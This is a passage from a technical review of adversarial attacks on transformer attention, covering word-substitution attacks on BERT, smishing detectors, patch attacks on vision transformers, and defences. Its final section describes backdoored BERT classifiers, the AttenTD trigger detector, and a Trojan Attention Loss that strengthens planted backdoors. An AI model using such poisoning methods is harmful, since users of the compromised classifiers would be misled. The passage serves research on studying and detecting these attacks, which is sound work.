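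In one of their examples, "I truly enjoyed my visit here", BERT gave the most attention to "truly", with a weight of 0.23, while "enjoyed" received 0.13. Replacing "enjoyed" with "jammed" flipped the label from positive to negative. The weight on that position hardly changed, and "truly" still received the most attention.

The LSTM has one attention step just before its output, so a heavily weighted position affects the label directly, whereas BERT's first layer is followed by eleven more. When Hsieh and colleagues used BERT's last layer instead, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. They didn't try the layers in between or single out the most important heads, so a better way of reading BERT's attention could still produce a better ranking.

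The success rates also overstate how often people would judge the classifier wrong. On Yelp, people shown the texts from the leave-one-out attack on BERT agreed with the original label only 64.6% of the time. Some replacements had reversed the meaning, such as changing "good" to "bad". An extra rule that kept the sentence's vector as close as possible to the original raised agreement to 68.8% and barely reduced the success rate.

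Attention may still be useful for saving effort. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, designed a black-box attack that takes its attention weights from a separate model. They trained this model on different data, using Yelp reviews when the target had learned from IMDB and the reverse. Each word's rank depends on the product

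score_i = α_i × P_i

where α_i is the word's attention weight in the separate model and P_i is the largest drop in the target's confidence when the attack tries synonyms for that word. To save queries, the attack groups altered texts with similar meanings by a technique called locality-sensitive hashing and tests one from each group.

A word with a higher weight can rank below one with a lower weight if its synonyms reduce confidence less. For example, a word with a weight of 0.4 whose synonyms lower confidence by 0.05 scores 0.02, while a word with a weight of 0.1 whose synonyms lower it by 0.3 scores 0.03. On average, the attack needed 75% fewer queries than four earlier attacks. It used at least 33% fewer than TextFooler, with a success rate less than 2% lower.

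It's hard to say how much of the reduction in queries comes from attention, because the overall comparison changes two things at once. The attention weights replace a deletion test that needs one query per word, and the hashing reduces the number of synonyms to try. More importantly, the weights come from a different model than the target. If they help, it's because words that matter in one set of reviews tend to matter in another. That wouldn't show whether the target's own attention is skewed.

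Neither study compared attention with a gradient ranking of words, nor did Hao and colleagues when they tested their attribution triggers. Most of the evidence comparing methods at the same number of edits therefore comes from the 2019 result, in which leave-one-out clearly beat attention on BERT.

### The 2026 smishing study

Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, appear to show a far larger benefit from targeting attention. They trained five detectors of smishing (phishing by text message) on 27,037 English and Swahili messages, 356 of them malicious. Two of the detectors, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, were multilingual transformers.

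For these two, the attack averages the heads of the last layer, ranks the tokens by attention and edits the top 3, 6 or 10. It has three kinds of edit. Character edits use lookalike letters, invisible characters or misspellings, structural edits add or remove spaces and punctuation, and code-switching translates words between English and Swahili. Google's Gemini wrote the altered messages. The measure of damage is the share of the original F1 score that the detector loses:

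RDR = (F1_clean − F1_attacked) / F1_clean

| Kind of edit | Tokens targeted | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 3 | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| | 6 | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| | 10 | 15.2% | 23.3% |
| Structural | 3 | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| | 6 | 18.6% | 9.6% |
| | 10 | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| Code-switching | 3 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| | 6 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| | 10 | 2.7% | 4.8% |

In preliminary experiments, edits that ignored attention lowered both models' F1 scores by less than 3%. Chiuseni and colleagues take the contrast with the 35% loss from targeted edits as a sign that untargeted attacks make transformers look less fragile than they are. The small losses are plausible, since mild edits also had little effect on the spam filter in *Evasion Attacks*. Changing letters to digits even made that filter catch a message it had missed.

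But the contrast doesn't separate the effect of which words were edited from the effect of how many were. A full text message of 160 characters has perhaps 25 to 30 words, so ten edits can alter a third of it, and more of a shorter one. With only three edits, attacks on XLM-RoBERTa's most attended tokens lowered its performance by between 0.2% and 1.6%, no more than the untargeted attacks did. The preliminary result isn't broken down by kind or number of edits, so it can't serve as a matched comparison. Chiuseni and colleagues plan to add a matched comparison using randomly chosen tokens.

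The damage depends heavily on the kind of edit. When the attack translated the ten tokens mBERT attended to most, performance fell by 2.7%, compared with 32.2% when it changed their spacing. Multilingual models represent a word and its translation similarly, so translation preserves the evidence the classifier uses. Broken spacing splits words into unfamiliar fragments, and it might reduce performance nearly as much if applied to ten random words.

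XLM-RoBERTa had the higher F1 score on clean messages, 0.957 against 0.943, but its score fell more under heavy character edits. Chiuseni and colleagues suggest that its attention is more concentrated, which makes it more vulnerable to edits to important words. They did not measure the concentration of either model's attention. Comparing the entropy or largest weight of each model's attention on the same messages would at least have shown whether the difference exists.

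The rest of the table doesn't fit the explanation well. If XLM-RoBERTa's decisions depended mostly on two or three words, editing the top three should have hurt it badly. But it lost less than mBERT to every kind of edit at three tokens, and less to character and structural edits at six. It lost more than mBERT to those two kinds of edit only at ten tokens.

The test set also had only about 71 malicious messages. The clean F1 scores are consistent with both models catching 66 of them, with three false alarms for mBERT and one for XLM-RoBERTa. If the false alarms stayed the same under attack, mBERT caught about 49 messages under the heaviest character edits and XLM-RoBERTa about 42. The claim about sharper attention therefore rests on a difference of seven or eight messages between single trained copies of the two models. With three character edits, XLM-RoBERTa caught about five more messages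 than mBERT.

The study's classical detectors show that a model can rely heavily on particular words without using attention. A random forest and a boosted-tree model, which use counts of words and short phrases, lost 95% and 99% of their F1 scores under the heaviest character edits, even though the attack on them was untargeted. They no longer recognised a word once a lookalike replaced one of its letters. The transformers split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces and could often still use some of those pieces.

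### HackAttend: changing the attention instead of the words

Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, report a 98% success rate from changing 1% of the attention. Their method, HackAttend, leaves the text unchanged and blocks individual links inside BERT, so that one token can no longer attend to another in a particular head. For a 15-token text, a head's attention table has 225 cells, and HackAttend blocks two of them.

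To choose the cells, the method first switches off each layer in turn to see which ones the prediction depends on, then does the same for the heads in those layers. Within a head, it ranks the cells by how strongly they affect the model's error, as measured by the gradient, and blocks the top 1%. If the prediction is still correct, it moves on to the next head, up to 12 heads in each of 12 layers. The table compares this with choosing layers, heads and cells at random.

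| Task | Accuracy before the attack | HackAttend's success rate | Random blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM, questions about dialogues | 64.7% | 98.9% | 61.7% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.6% | 99.9% | 88.4% |
| ReClor, logical reasoning | 51.8% | 100% | 77.9% |
| SST-2, film review sentiment | 93.9% | 27.4% | 0.6% |

The near-perfect results come from three multiple-choice tasks that BERT does poorly on. Its accuracy on HellaSwag is under 40% before the attack, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Many of its correct answers are probably close calls, which would explain why random blocking overturns most of them given enough tries. On SST-2, the only one of the four tasks that resembles spam filtering or sentiment analysis, HackAttend fails nearly three times out of four. Liong and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends more on individual keywords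 and less on connections between distant words.

HackAttend also compares attention weights with gradients, which the word attacks do not, though it targets links inside the model. On ReClor, blocking random links in carefully chosen heads succeeded 77.6% of the time and took an average of 47 queries. Blocking the links with the largest attention weights always succeeded and took an average of 23 queries, while choosing links by gradient always succeeded and took 7. Large weights therefore help identify which links matter, but gradients help more. The usefulness of large weights is less surprising than it sounds, because blocking a heavily weighted link removes more of a head's input than blocking a lightly weighted one.

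HackAttend sets chosen attention weights to exactly zero, which someone who can only send text to a classifier can't do. A new word changes a query, a key and a value in every head of the first layer, and these changes affect later layers, but the softmax still gives every token some weight. Anyone who could set weights to zero while the model is running could also overwrite the label. Liong and colleagues say they aim to understand the model's structure, not to propose a real-world attack.

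Blocking links can only remove evidence or give more weight to what remains. Like shuffling the weights or deleting words, it would miss the weak spot in the four-word review, where the label flips only if a negative word replaces "gripping". The two kinds of attack also differed in speed on real sentences. HackAttend took 0.6 seconds per successful attack on ReClor, compared with 1.9 for TextFooler, but 23.8 seconds on SST-2, compared with 0.4 for TextFooler.

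## Image patches that capture attention

An attacker who sticks a printed patch on a road sign chooses the patch's content, so they don't need to know which parts of the sign a classifier attends to. A single token from the patch with a high enough attention score can take most of the weight in a head, even if that head spreads its attention evenly over the clean image.

### How much attention one token can take

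Suppose a head gives all n tokens of an image the same attention score, and a patch then raises one token's score by s. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so we can set the other scores to 0. Each of their exponentials is then 1, and the patch's weight is

w = e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

The table gives this weight for an image of 197 tokens. The last column is the slope, w(1 − w), which is how fast the weight grows as s increases.

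| Lead in score, s | Patch's weight, w | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.009 |

The patch gets half the attention when s = ln(n − 1), or 5.28 for 197 tokens. A larger image with 577 tokens raises the required s only to 6.36, so adding tokens gives little protection.

Skew on the clean image can even make capture look harder. Suppose a patch of plain background already acts as a sink, with a score of 7 and 85% of the attention. An attacker's patch with a score of 5 then gets 10% of the weight, compared with 43% if the sink were absent. But if the sink's value vector is close to zero, the output depends mainly on how the other patches share the remaining attention, and the attacker's patch still gets 43% of that.

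The formula assumes that every query gives the patch the same score. In a trained head the queries differ, and the patch must draw attention from all of them with a single key.

### Attention-Fool: attacking the scores directly

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, showed that one key can often attract nearly all the queries, and that ordinary attacks make little use of this. Their white-box attack, Attention-Fool, uses gradients to optimise the pixels of a patch separately for each image.

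A patch can change a head's output through the values or through the attention weights. For a small change, the two effects add up:

change in output ≈ A × (change in V) + (change in A) × V

Lovisotto and colleagues compared the part of the gradient that runs through the attention weights with the part that runs through the values. They did this in Vision Transformers (ViTs) and in DeiTs, which have much the same design but need less training data. In the early and middle layers, the part through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller. An attack that follows the gradient therefore treats the attention weights as almost fixed and works mainly through the values. The imbalance was milder in the last layer, where the median ratio of the weaker part to the stronger ranged from 0.10 to 0.47.

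The slope in the table shows how this can happen. A patch that receives almost no attention gains very little attention from a slightly higher score, so the gradient gives the attacker little indication that raising the score further would help, even though a large enough increase would capture the head.

Attention-Fool avoids the problem by rewarding the scores themselves, before softmax. For head h in layer l, the attacker tries to increase

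L = (1/n) Σ_j B_jp

where B_jp is the score between token j's query and the patch's key. The attack first rescales queries and keys to an average length of 1, so that heads can be compared. It then combines the heads and layers with a smooth maximum, log Σ e^L, which favours those where capture is already going well. A variant counts only the query of the CLS token. Either way, the attacker adds the result to the usual classification loss.

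The rescaling was essential to the attack. The standard-sized ViT-B classified about 80% of the images correctly when the attack left out the rescaling, and 0.1% when the attack included it.

One key can attract many different queries because, in trained models, the queries often form one cluster and the keys another, far away. All the queries are then in roughly the same direction from the keys, so moving one key in that direction raises its score with all of them. If queries and keys were intermingled, moving a key towards some queries would move it away from others.

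Lovisotto and colleagues tested this on artificial data by searching for the smallest change to one token that would make at least 95% of queries give that token 99% of their attention. The required change shrank as the query and key matrices grew, as the vectors got longer, and as the average input moved further from zero, a shift that separates the clusters.

Training pushes real models towards these conditions. The product of the query and key matrices in the first layer of ViT-B could stretch a vector by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 in an untrained model. In DeiT-B the factor was 175, yet DeiT-B was harder to fool, so this factor alone doesn't predict which model is more vulnerable.

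### What the 2022 attacks achieved

The main test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The patch measured 16 by 16 pixels, sat in the top left corner and replaced one token. It covered 0.5% of a 224-pixel image and 0.17% of a 384-pixel one. The table gives accuracy in percent when the patch is made with the stronger version of the optimiser and the attention loss aimed at CLS. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, an image classifier that builds features from small neighbourhoods of pixels.

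| Model | Clean images | Patch, ordinary loss | Patch, with attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T (tiny) | 73.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T (tiny) | 69.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 49.0 | – |

ViT-T's accuracy fell to 0% with both the attention loss and the ordinary loss, so this result can't show whether the attention loss makes the attack stronger. The high-resolution ViT-B gives better evidence, because switching from the ordinary loss to the attention loss lowered its accuracy from 13% to 2%. For the high-resolution DeiT-B, the switch made almost no difference, and the ordinary loss did slightly better when the patch was in the centre of the image. Small patches are therefore very effective against these models, but attention capture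 explains only part of the drop in accuracy.

The attack's success also depended on the patch's size and the attacker's access to gradients. ViT-B's accuracy was 50.1% with an 8 by 8 patch and 49.8% with a full-sized patch found by a black-box random search. An attacker who can't compute gradients, on the target or on a similar model, would find this kind of attack much harder.

The clearest case of capture causing errors comes from DETR, a transformer that draws boxes around objects instead of assigning one label to the image. Lovisotto and colleagues optimised a patch using a loss that measured only the attention it attracted in the first transformer layer. On a version of DETR built on the convolutional network ResNet-101, the patch reduced mean average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 100, from 54.4 to 2.1. The patch covered less than 0.64% of the image, and the score ignored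 boxes that lay mostly over it. A patch optimised with the ordinary loss on the model's output reduced the score only to 31.8. The attention loss had a smaller advantage on the ResNet-50 version, where the score fell to 29.5, compared with 34.9 for the ordinary loss.

### Patch-Fool: attacking the most attended patch

Attention-Fool fixes the patch's location in advance. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses attention on the clean image to choose the location, so it tests more directly whether skew reveals a weak spot. It adds up the attention each patch receives from all tokens and heads in the fifth layer and attacks the patch with the highest total. The attacker may change every pixel in that patch by any amount.

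Fu and colleagues compared this choice with choosing a patch at random and with choosing the patch whose pixels have the largest gradients. All three versions used only the classification loss. The table gives accuracy in percent on 2,500 ImageNet photographs after an attack on one patch.

| Model | Random patch | Largest gradients | Most attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti (tiny) | 5.2 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
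| DeiT-S (small) | 7.4 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| DeiT-B | 24.8 | 24.7 | 22.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 31.6 | 24.0 | – |

Attacking the most attended patch instead of a random one gained the attacker only one to three points. The random attack had already left the two smaller models with little accuracy to lose, but DeiT-B still classified a quarter of the images correctly after it, and choosing the patch by attention helped only slightly there too. Attention on the clean input is a weak guide to where to attack, as it was for BERT, where attacking the most attended word was barely better than attacking the least attended one.

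Patch-Fool also optimizes the altered patch to attract attention. It measures attention after softmax, where the gradient can be tiny. The gradient for attracting attention can also conflict with the gradient for causing an error, so Fu and colleagues remove the conflicting part. With this correction, the attention loss lowered DeiT-B's accuracy from 22.1% to 19.0%. Simply adding the attention and error losses together made the attack much weaker, leaving accuracy at 63.5%.

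Lovisotto and colleagues report that Patch-Fool's loss did much worse than theirs, leaving DeiT-B with 52.9% accuracy instead of 13.1%. They attribute this to Patch-Fool's use of attention weights instead of scores. But the ordinary loss alone lowered accuracy to 16.8% in their tests, so adding Patch-Fool's attention term seems to have weakened the attack. They also replaced Patch-Fool's optimiser and don't mention keeping its correction for conflicting gradients, which may explain much of the gap.

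### When transformers are weaker than convolutional networks

Earlier studies had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks to tiny changes spread over a whole image. Fu and colleagues found that the ranking depends on how strong and how concentrated the change is. These are accuracies in percent for two models of similar size:

| What the attacker may change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
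|---|---|---|
| One patch, each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels | 66.8 | 51.2 |
| One patch, each pixel by at most 128 levels | 14.5 | 24.6 |
| One patch, without limit | 6.3 | 24.0 |
| 0.05% of all pixels, within one patch | 69.0 | 57.0 |
| 0.4% of all pixels, within one patch | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| 0.4% of all pixels, anywhere in the image | 6.8 | 0.4 |

The transformer was less robust when the attacker could change one token drastically and more robust when the changes were mild or scattered. This fits the capture formula, in which a small rise in one token's score has almost no effect but a large rise gives that token most of the head's attention. The result doesn't prove capture, because a drastic change to a token also changes its value vector.

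Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, had found a similar pattern on 300 photographs. With one 16 by 16 patch altered, accuracy was 13.6% for ViT, 17.3% for DeiT, 19.9% for ResNet-50 and 49.5% for ResNet-101. When the patch was smaller than a token, the transformers were no longer at a disadvantage. ResNet-50's accuracy was much closer to that of either transformer than to ResNet-101's, so comparing transformers with convolutional networks as groups is rather coarse.

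Joshi and colleagues also tested MLP-Mixer, which splits images into patches as a transformer does but has no attention. When the attacker could alter five patches by one brightness level per pixel, accuracy dropped to 6.0% for MLP-Mixer, 6.3% for DeiT, 15.3% for ViT and 32.9% for ResNet-101. Some of the weakness to altered patches may therefore come from dividing an image into tokens rather than from attention.

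When Joshi and colleagues changed about 0.5% of the pixels, chosen from anywhere in the image, ViT and DeiT did worse than ResNet-50, but Fu and colleagues found the opposite for DeiT. The result seems to depend on how each attack picks and changes its pixels.

### Token overfocusing

In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) studied how ordinary image damage affects skewed attention. They averaged the last layer's attention over its heads and found a few bright columns in the resulting maps, meaning that most tokens in an image attended to the same few patches. They call this token overfocusing and identify it by looking at the maps, without setting a numerical threshold.

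Adding random noise to an image often changed which patches were important. In the baseline model, FAN, a transformer designed for robustness, the attention maps for clean and noisy versions of an image had very low cosine similarity, a measure that equals 1 when two maps have the same pattern. FAN's heads also tended to focus on the same patches, with an average similarity between heads of 0.63, so they provided little redundancy.

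Guo and colleagues changed training in two ways. Token-aware Average Pooling blends each token with its neighbours before attention, and a small predictor chooses how far apart those neighbours should be. The Attention Diversification Loss discourages tokens from all attending to the same places. It sets weights below 2/N to zero, where N is the number of tokens, and then penalises

(1/N) Σ_i cos(A_i, Ā)

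where A_i is the attention row of token i and Ā is the average row.

With both changes, the error score fell from 46.1 to 43.7 on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. The pooling alone brought it to 44.9 and the loss alone to 44.4. Accuracy on clean images rose from 83.9% to 84.3%. The error fell most for noise, from 40.1 to 33.9 in the case of Gaussian noise, but rose slightly for elastic distortion. Similarity between heads dropped to 0.27.

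The diversification loss doesn't necessarily spread attention out, though. If every token attends only to itself, each row is as concentrated as possible, but the rows have almost nothing in common, so the penalty is small. Guo and colleagues found that training with this loss alone produced such a diagonal pattern. This pattern is also almost guaranteed to be stable under noise, because each token keeps attending to its own position.

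The improvement therefore supports reducing dependence on the same few patches, but not a general rule that higher entropy makes a classifier safer. Noise and blur are also much easier to withstand than an optimised patch. Guo and colleagues didn't attack their models, so we don't know whether retraining makes it harder for such a patch to capture the models' attention.

### Robustness Tokens and massive activations

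A defender can also use extra tokens. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) adds ten learned tokens to each image without changing the model's other parameters. Training adjusts the tokens so that the model's output stays nearly the same for clean images and moves back towards the clean output for attacked ones. Training takes fewer than 200 steps with eight images each.

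Pulfer and colleagues tested attacks that make tiny changes to the whole image. These attacks reduced the accuracy of the largest DINOv2 model from 85.2% to 0.3%, while the version with Robustness Tokens kept 63.1%. For the smallest model, the tokens raised accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 31.9%. The researchers call these attacks white-box, although the attacker optimised every image against the original model, without knowing the secret tokens. Someone who learned the tokens, or trained a similar set, could run an adaptive attack. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't test it.

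They conjecture that attacks work partly by disturbing massive activations, the few extremely large numbers that tend to accompany attention sinks. As evidence, they compare the largest activation in each layer of three large models for one image and its attacked copy. The attack made these activations much smaller in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP but larger in DeiT-III. The added tokens returned the activations to their usual level in DINOv2 and pushed them above that level in OpenCLIP.

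This remains a conjecture. One image per model is very little evidence, and an attack that changes a model's output will also change many of its internal activations. The tokens also helped smaller models in which researchers haven't observed massive activations, so restoring those activations can't be the whole explanation.

The same experiments tested DINOv2 with and without register tokens, extra learned tokens that take over the role of sinks. Su and colleagues explain that with registers, patches of plain background no longer attract abnormal attention. The attack left the largest model with 0.9% accuracy when it had registers and 0.3% when it didn't. Moving the sinks out of the image clearly didn't protect the model from this attack, though with both figures so close to zero, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

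### Patch attacks on newer models

The Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool figures are for models from 2020 and 2021, so they shouldn't be taken as success rates for current classifiers. More recent tests show that patches can still work, but these tests differ too much from the 2022 tests to reveal a trend.

In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) trained four models to tell whether an image showed a person. They then optimised patches, creased as if printed on clothing, to make the models miss the person. The success rate was 99.97% against DINO, 65.2% against its successor DINOv3, and 66.4% and 40.0% against two versions of ViT-B.

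These patches took up 30% to 60% of the image, roughly a hundred times the share in the Attention-Fool tests, and may have covered much of the person. Cools and colleagues don't report a comparison with a plain patch of the same size. They also count every missed person as a success for the attack, even one the model would have missed without the patch. That matters for DINOv3, which found only 68.6% of people in one clean test, although they report a clean accuracy of 94.2% in another table. The attack wasn't designed to attract attention, so it isn't evidence of whether newer models' attention is easier to capture.

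Attention capture is still a common explanation for patch attacks. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes such patches as raising the attention that other tokens give to the patch's token. *Corrupting Attention* (2026), which studies object detectors, reports that earlier attacks that create a sink don't carry over directly to deformable attention, in which each token draws on a few sampled positions instead of the whole image. One attack got around this by using one patch to redirect the sampling positions towards a second patch. *Corrupting Attention* disrupts attention with faint changes across the whole image, without a patch or a sink. A detector or classifier can therefore be vulnerable to attacks on its attention even if no single token can capture that attention.

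### Does skew on clean images predict vulnerability?

None of these patch studies tested whether classifiers with more skewed attention on clean images were easier to capture. The closest evidence of such a link comes from *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that mark abnormal areas in images. It sorted brain scans into five groups by "attention degree", the average number of tokens that each token attends to in the last layer, and then attacked the scans with small changes to the whole image. The model's ability to locate abnormalities fell less in groups where attention was more spread out, both with and without adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data.

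This supports a link between concentrated attention on clean images and vulnerability, but the comparison is between images within one model, not between models. Scans with concentrated attention may also differ in other ways that make them easier to attack, such as tumour size. *PatchGuard* shows theoretically that an upper limit on the change an attacker needs can be higher when attention is spread out, but a higher upper limit doesn't mean that the attacker needs a larger change.

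Nafez and colleagues also added a training term that raises small attention weights, alongside adversarial training. On the brain scans, the score for locating abnormalities under attack rose from 83.4 to 94.5 out of 100, and on a set of industrial images from 65.3 to 73.8. Making the term five times stronger reduced the industrial score to 65.6. Spreading attention more evenly helped up to a point, but the attacks made small changes across whole images, so the results don't show whether the same training would stop a patch from capturing a classifier's attention.

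## Backdoor triggers that capture attention

Someone who plants a backdoor chooses which token will flip the label, then trains the model to react to it. Lyu and colleagues asked whether such triggers work by capturing attention. They trained 1,375 BERT sentiment classifiers on reviews from IMDB, SST-2, Yelp and Amazon, about half of them with poisoned data. The triggers were characters, words or short phrases that express no sentiment. On average, the poisoned models gave the attacker's label to at least 96.8% of reviews containing the trigger. Their accuracy on ordinary reviews was within one percentage point of the clean models'.

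### Focus drifting

One poisoned model correctly classified a review beginning "Brilliant over-acting by Lesley Ann Warren" as positive. When the trigger "entirely" was added to the front, the model classified the review as negative, even though "entirely brilliant" is if anything stronger praise. In one attention head, many tokens gave their largest weight to "brilliant" before the insertion and to "entirely" afterward. Lyu and colleagues call this shift to the trigger attention focus drifting. In other heads, the attention moved from SEP or "acting" to "entirely".

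The table gives the share of models with at least one drifting head, with poisoned models before the slash and clean models after it.

| What the head focused on before | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment words | 79% / 10% | 74% / 16% | 82% / 5% | 81% / 8% |
| Separators | 86% / 1% | 80% / 1% | 93% / 1% | 89% / 0% |
| Other words | 81% / 18% | 81% / 28% | 89% / 12% | 91% / 28% |

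Separator heads best distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, because a neutral word almost never draws a clean model's attention away from SEP or a full stop. Attention drifting away from other words is weaker evidence, since it also occurred in up to 28% of clean models.

The trigger usually captured many heads at once. In the poisoned IMDB models, an average of about 14 separator heads, 5 sentiment heads and 7 others drifted, mostly in the last three layers. The trigger received 67% of the attention in the drifting separator heads, while the same kind of word received almost none in clean models. Entropy also fell on all four datasets, but it was measured only in heads that had already met the test for drifting, so the result doesn't describe the whole model.

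A heavy attention weight alone could mean that the trigger had merely become a sink, so Lyu and colleagues also computed self-attention attributions, which account for how much the output responds to each weight. In the drifting separator heads on IMDB, the trigger's average attribution was 0.14 in poisoned models and 0.00 in clean ones, which shows that the captured attention did affect the prediction.

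### How much of the backdoor runs through the drifting heads

Lyu and colleagues removed the drifting heads and measured accuracy on reviews containing the trigger. The table shows the gain in percentage points.

| Heads removed | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting sentiment heads | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Drifting separator heads | 22.3 | 15.0 | 21.6 | 16.5 |
| Drifting heads of other kinds | 6.0 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
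| All drifting heads | 30.8 | 23.2 | 32.0 | 21.7 |

Before pruning, the attack success rates imply an accuracy of 0% to 3% on these reviews. Adding the gains gives about 34% on IMDB and 22% on Amazon, so the models still misclassified at least two thirds of the poisoned reviews. These results support only the claim that drifting heads carry part of the effect, although Lyu and colleagues presented the test as a way to confirm that drifting is the main cause of the errors.

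Even that part is uncertain, because some of the gain could come from general damage to the models. The IMDB models lost perhaps a quarter of their 96 heads, and a model damaged badly enough to guess at random would get 50% of these reviews right. Lyu and colleagues don't report a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen heads, which would have shown how much of the gain came from damage. Their pruning also blocked the residual connection around each removed head, so it cut off more than the attention.

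The remaining errors show that the trigger can affect the output in other ways. A head may give the trigger moderate weight without reaching the threshold for drifting. The attacker also trained the final classification layers, which may have learned to respond to small traces of the trigger. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to rely on words that received very little attention, which shows that a trigger doesn't need much attention to work.

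*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Ji, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives attention a larger role, naming the manipulation of attention scores as the leading factor in its attack's success. The attack poisons a general-purpose model before anyone turns it into a classifier, by training it to produce a fixed CLS vector whenever the trigger appears. CLS can access the trigger only through attention, so attention must be involved, but that doesn't require a few heads to concentrate on the trigger.

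*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar gap between detecting a trigger and responding to it in language models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain features from the running sum that connects the layers did suppress it. Likewise, an attention head that reliably attends to a trigger could be a good detector of the backdoor without causing the wrong label.

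### AttenTD: searching for the trigger

Lyu and colleagues turned focus drifting into a detector, AttenTD, which decides whether a whole model contains a backdoor. It needs access to the attention weights, but it doesn't need to know the trigger. It works as follows:

1. Take 80 clean IMDB sentences, half positive and half negative, and cut each to at most 16 tokens.
2. Insert each of 5,486 neutral words into the sentences, one word at a time. Keep a word as a candidate if it flips the label of 90% of the sentences.
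3. Build candidate phrases from the five words that most reduce the model's average confidence in the correct label, in case the trigger has several words.
4. Insert each candidate into the sentences again and look for drifting heads. If a candidate produces them, classify the model as poisoned.

The 90% rule presumably applies to sentences of one label, since a trigger that always produces "negative" can't flip a sentence that was already negative. The search is thorough but takes a lot of computation, with almost 439,000 classifications needed for the single words alone.

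AttenTD's accuracy was 0.97 on IMDB, 0.95 on SST-2, 0.94 on Yelp and 0.97 on Amazon. About half of the models were poisoned, so guessing would give about 0.5. Four other detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.73, but the comparison was biased in AttenTD's favor because three of them came from image classification, where a search can adjust pixels gradually, and the fourth was designed for recurrent networks.

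Lyu and colleagues don't report how accurate the search would be without the attention check. A neutral word that flips nearly every sentence is already strong evidence of a backdoor, but the check could still prevent false alarms, because an ordinary classifier may have a few words that flip most 16-token texts. The check matters more for phrases, which the published algorithm passes on to it without first testing whether they flip labels. But AttenTD could apply the 90% rule to phrases too, so this doesn't show that it needs the attention check.

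Lyu's later work suggests that detecting a backdoor depends mostly on the search for its trigger. In his doctoral dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) remarks that anyone who knew the trigger could check how often it flips the label. He also describes a newer detector, TABDet, which inserts candidate triggers and examines only the model's output scores. He chose these scores over attention weights because they are more consistent across tasks and model designs.

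The high accuracy also depends on the word list. The attackers in the experiment picked triggers from 1,450 neutral words and characters in a published lexicon of subjective language. AttenTD's list came from the same family of lexicons. A real attacker could use a rare string such as "cf", which no list of neutral English words would contain.

### Clean inputs look normal

If a poisoned model's attention looked unusual on ordinary text, a defender could detect the backdoor without searching for the trigger. Lyu tested this by averaging attention entropy over all heads on 80 randomly chosen clean texts. Clean and poisoned models had similar entropy across many kinds of backdoor. Lyu attributes occasional differences to the choice of texts and concludes that a defender can't rely on entropy to reveal a backdoor without the trigger.

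This is the most direct evidence in the backdoor studies against treating skew on clean inputs as a warning sign. The models had a severe weakness, and the usual measure of skew didn't show it. An average over all heads can hide a few unusual ones, but Lyu also plotted how much attention each head gave to CLS, SEP, commas and full stops. The heads he trained to attend to a trigger didn't stand out from the others.

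Poisoned and clean models differed once the text contained the trigger. The 1% of heads that attended to the trigger most gave it 89% of their attention in poisoned models and 21% in clean ones. On clean texts, the dissertation reports almost the same average attention weight per token for both types of model (0.040 and 0.039), but that average depends only on text length.

As expected, the clean pattern survives. The attacker trains the model on many unaltered texts with correct labels, which keeps its ordinary behaviour intact, and has no reason to change the model's attention on texts without the trigger.

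Entropy may miss a backdoor even when the trigger is present, because it doesn't depend on which token gets the most attention. *Assimilation Matters* (2025), which studies models that connect text with images, compared a clean and a poisoned model on the prompt "zzzz a man with glasses", where "zzzz" was the trigger. The clean model concentrated its attention on the start token, and the poisoned model on "zzzz".

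### Training a model to attend to the trigger

Lyu also used focus drifting to strengthen attacks. His Trojan Attention Loss picks H heads at random in each layer and rewards them during training for attending to the trigger. For a poisoned text of n tokens with the trigger at position t, the added loss is

L_TAL = −(1/nH) Σ_h Σ_i A_it^(h)

L_TAL is the average attention weight that the trigger receives in the chosen heads, with a minus sign. Its lowest value is −1, when all attention in those heads goes to the trigger. The attacker computes L_TAL only on poisoned texts and adds it to the ordinary classification losses on clean and poisoned texts. The method requires control of the training process, whereas an ordinary poisoning attack may need only access to the data.

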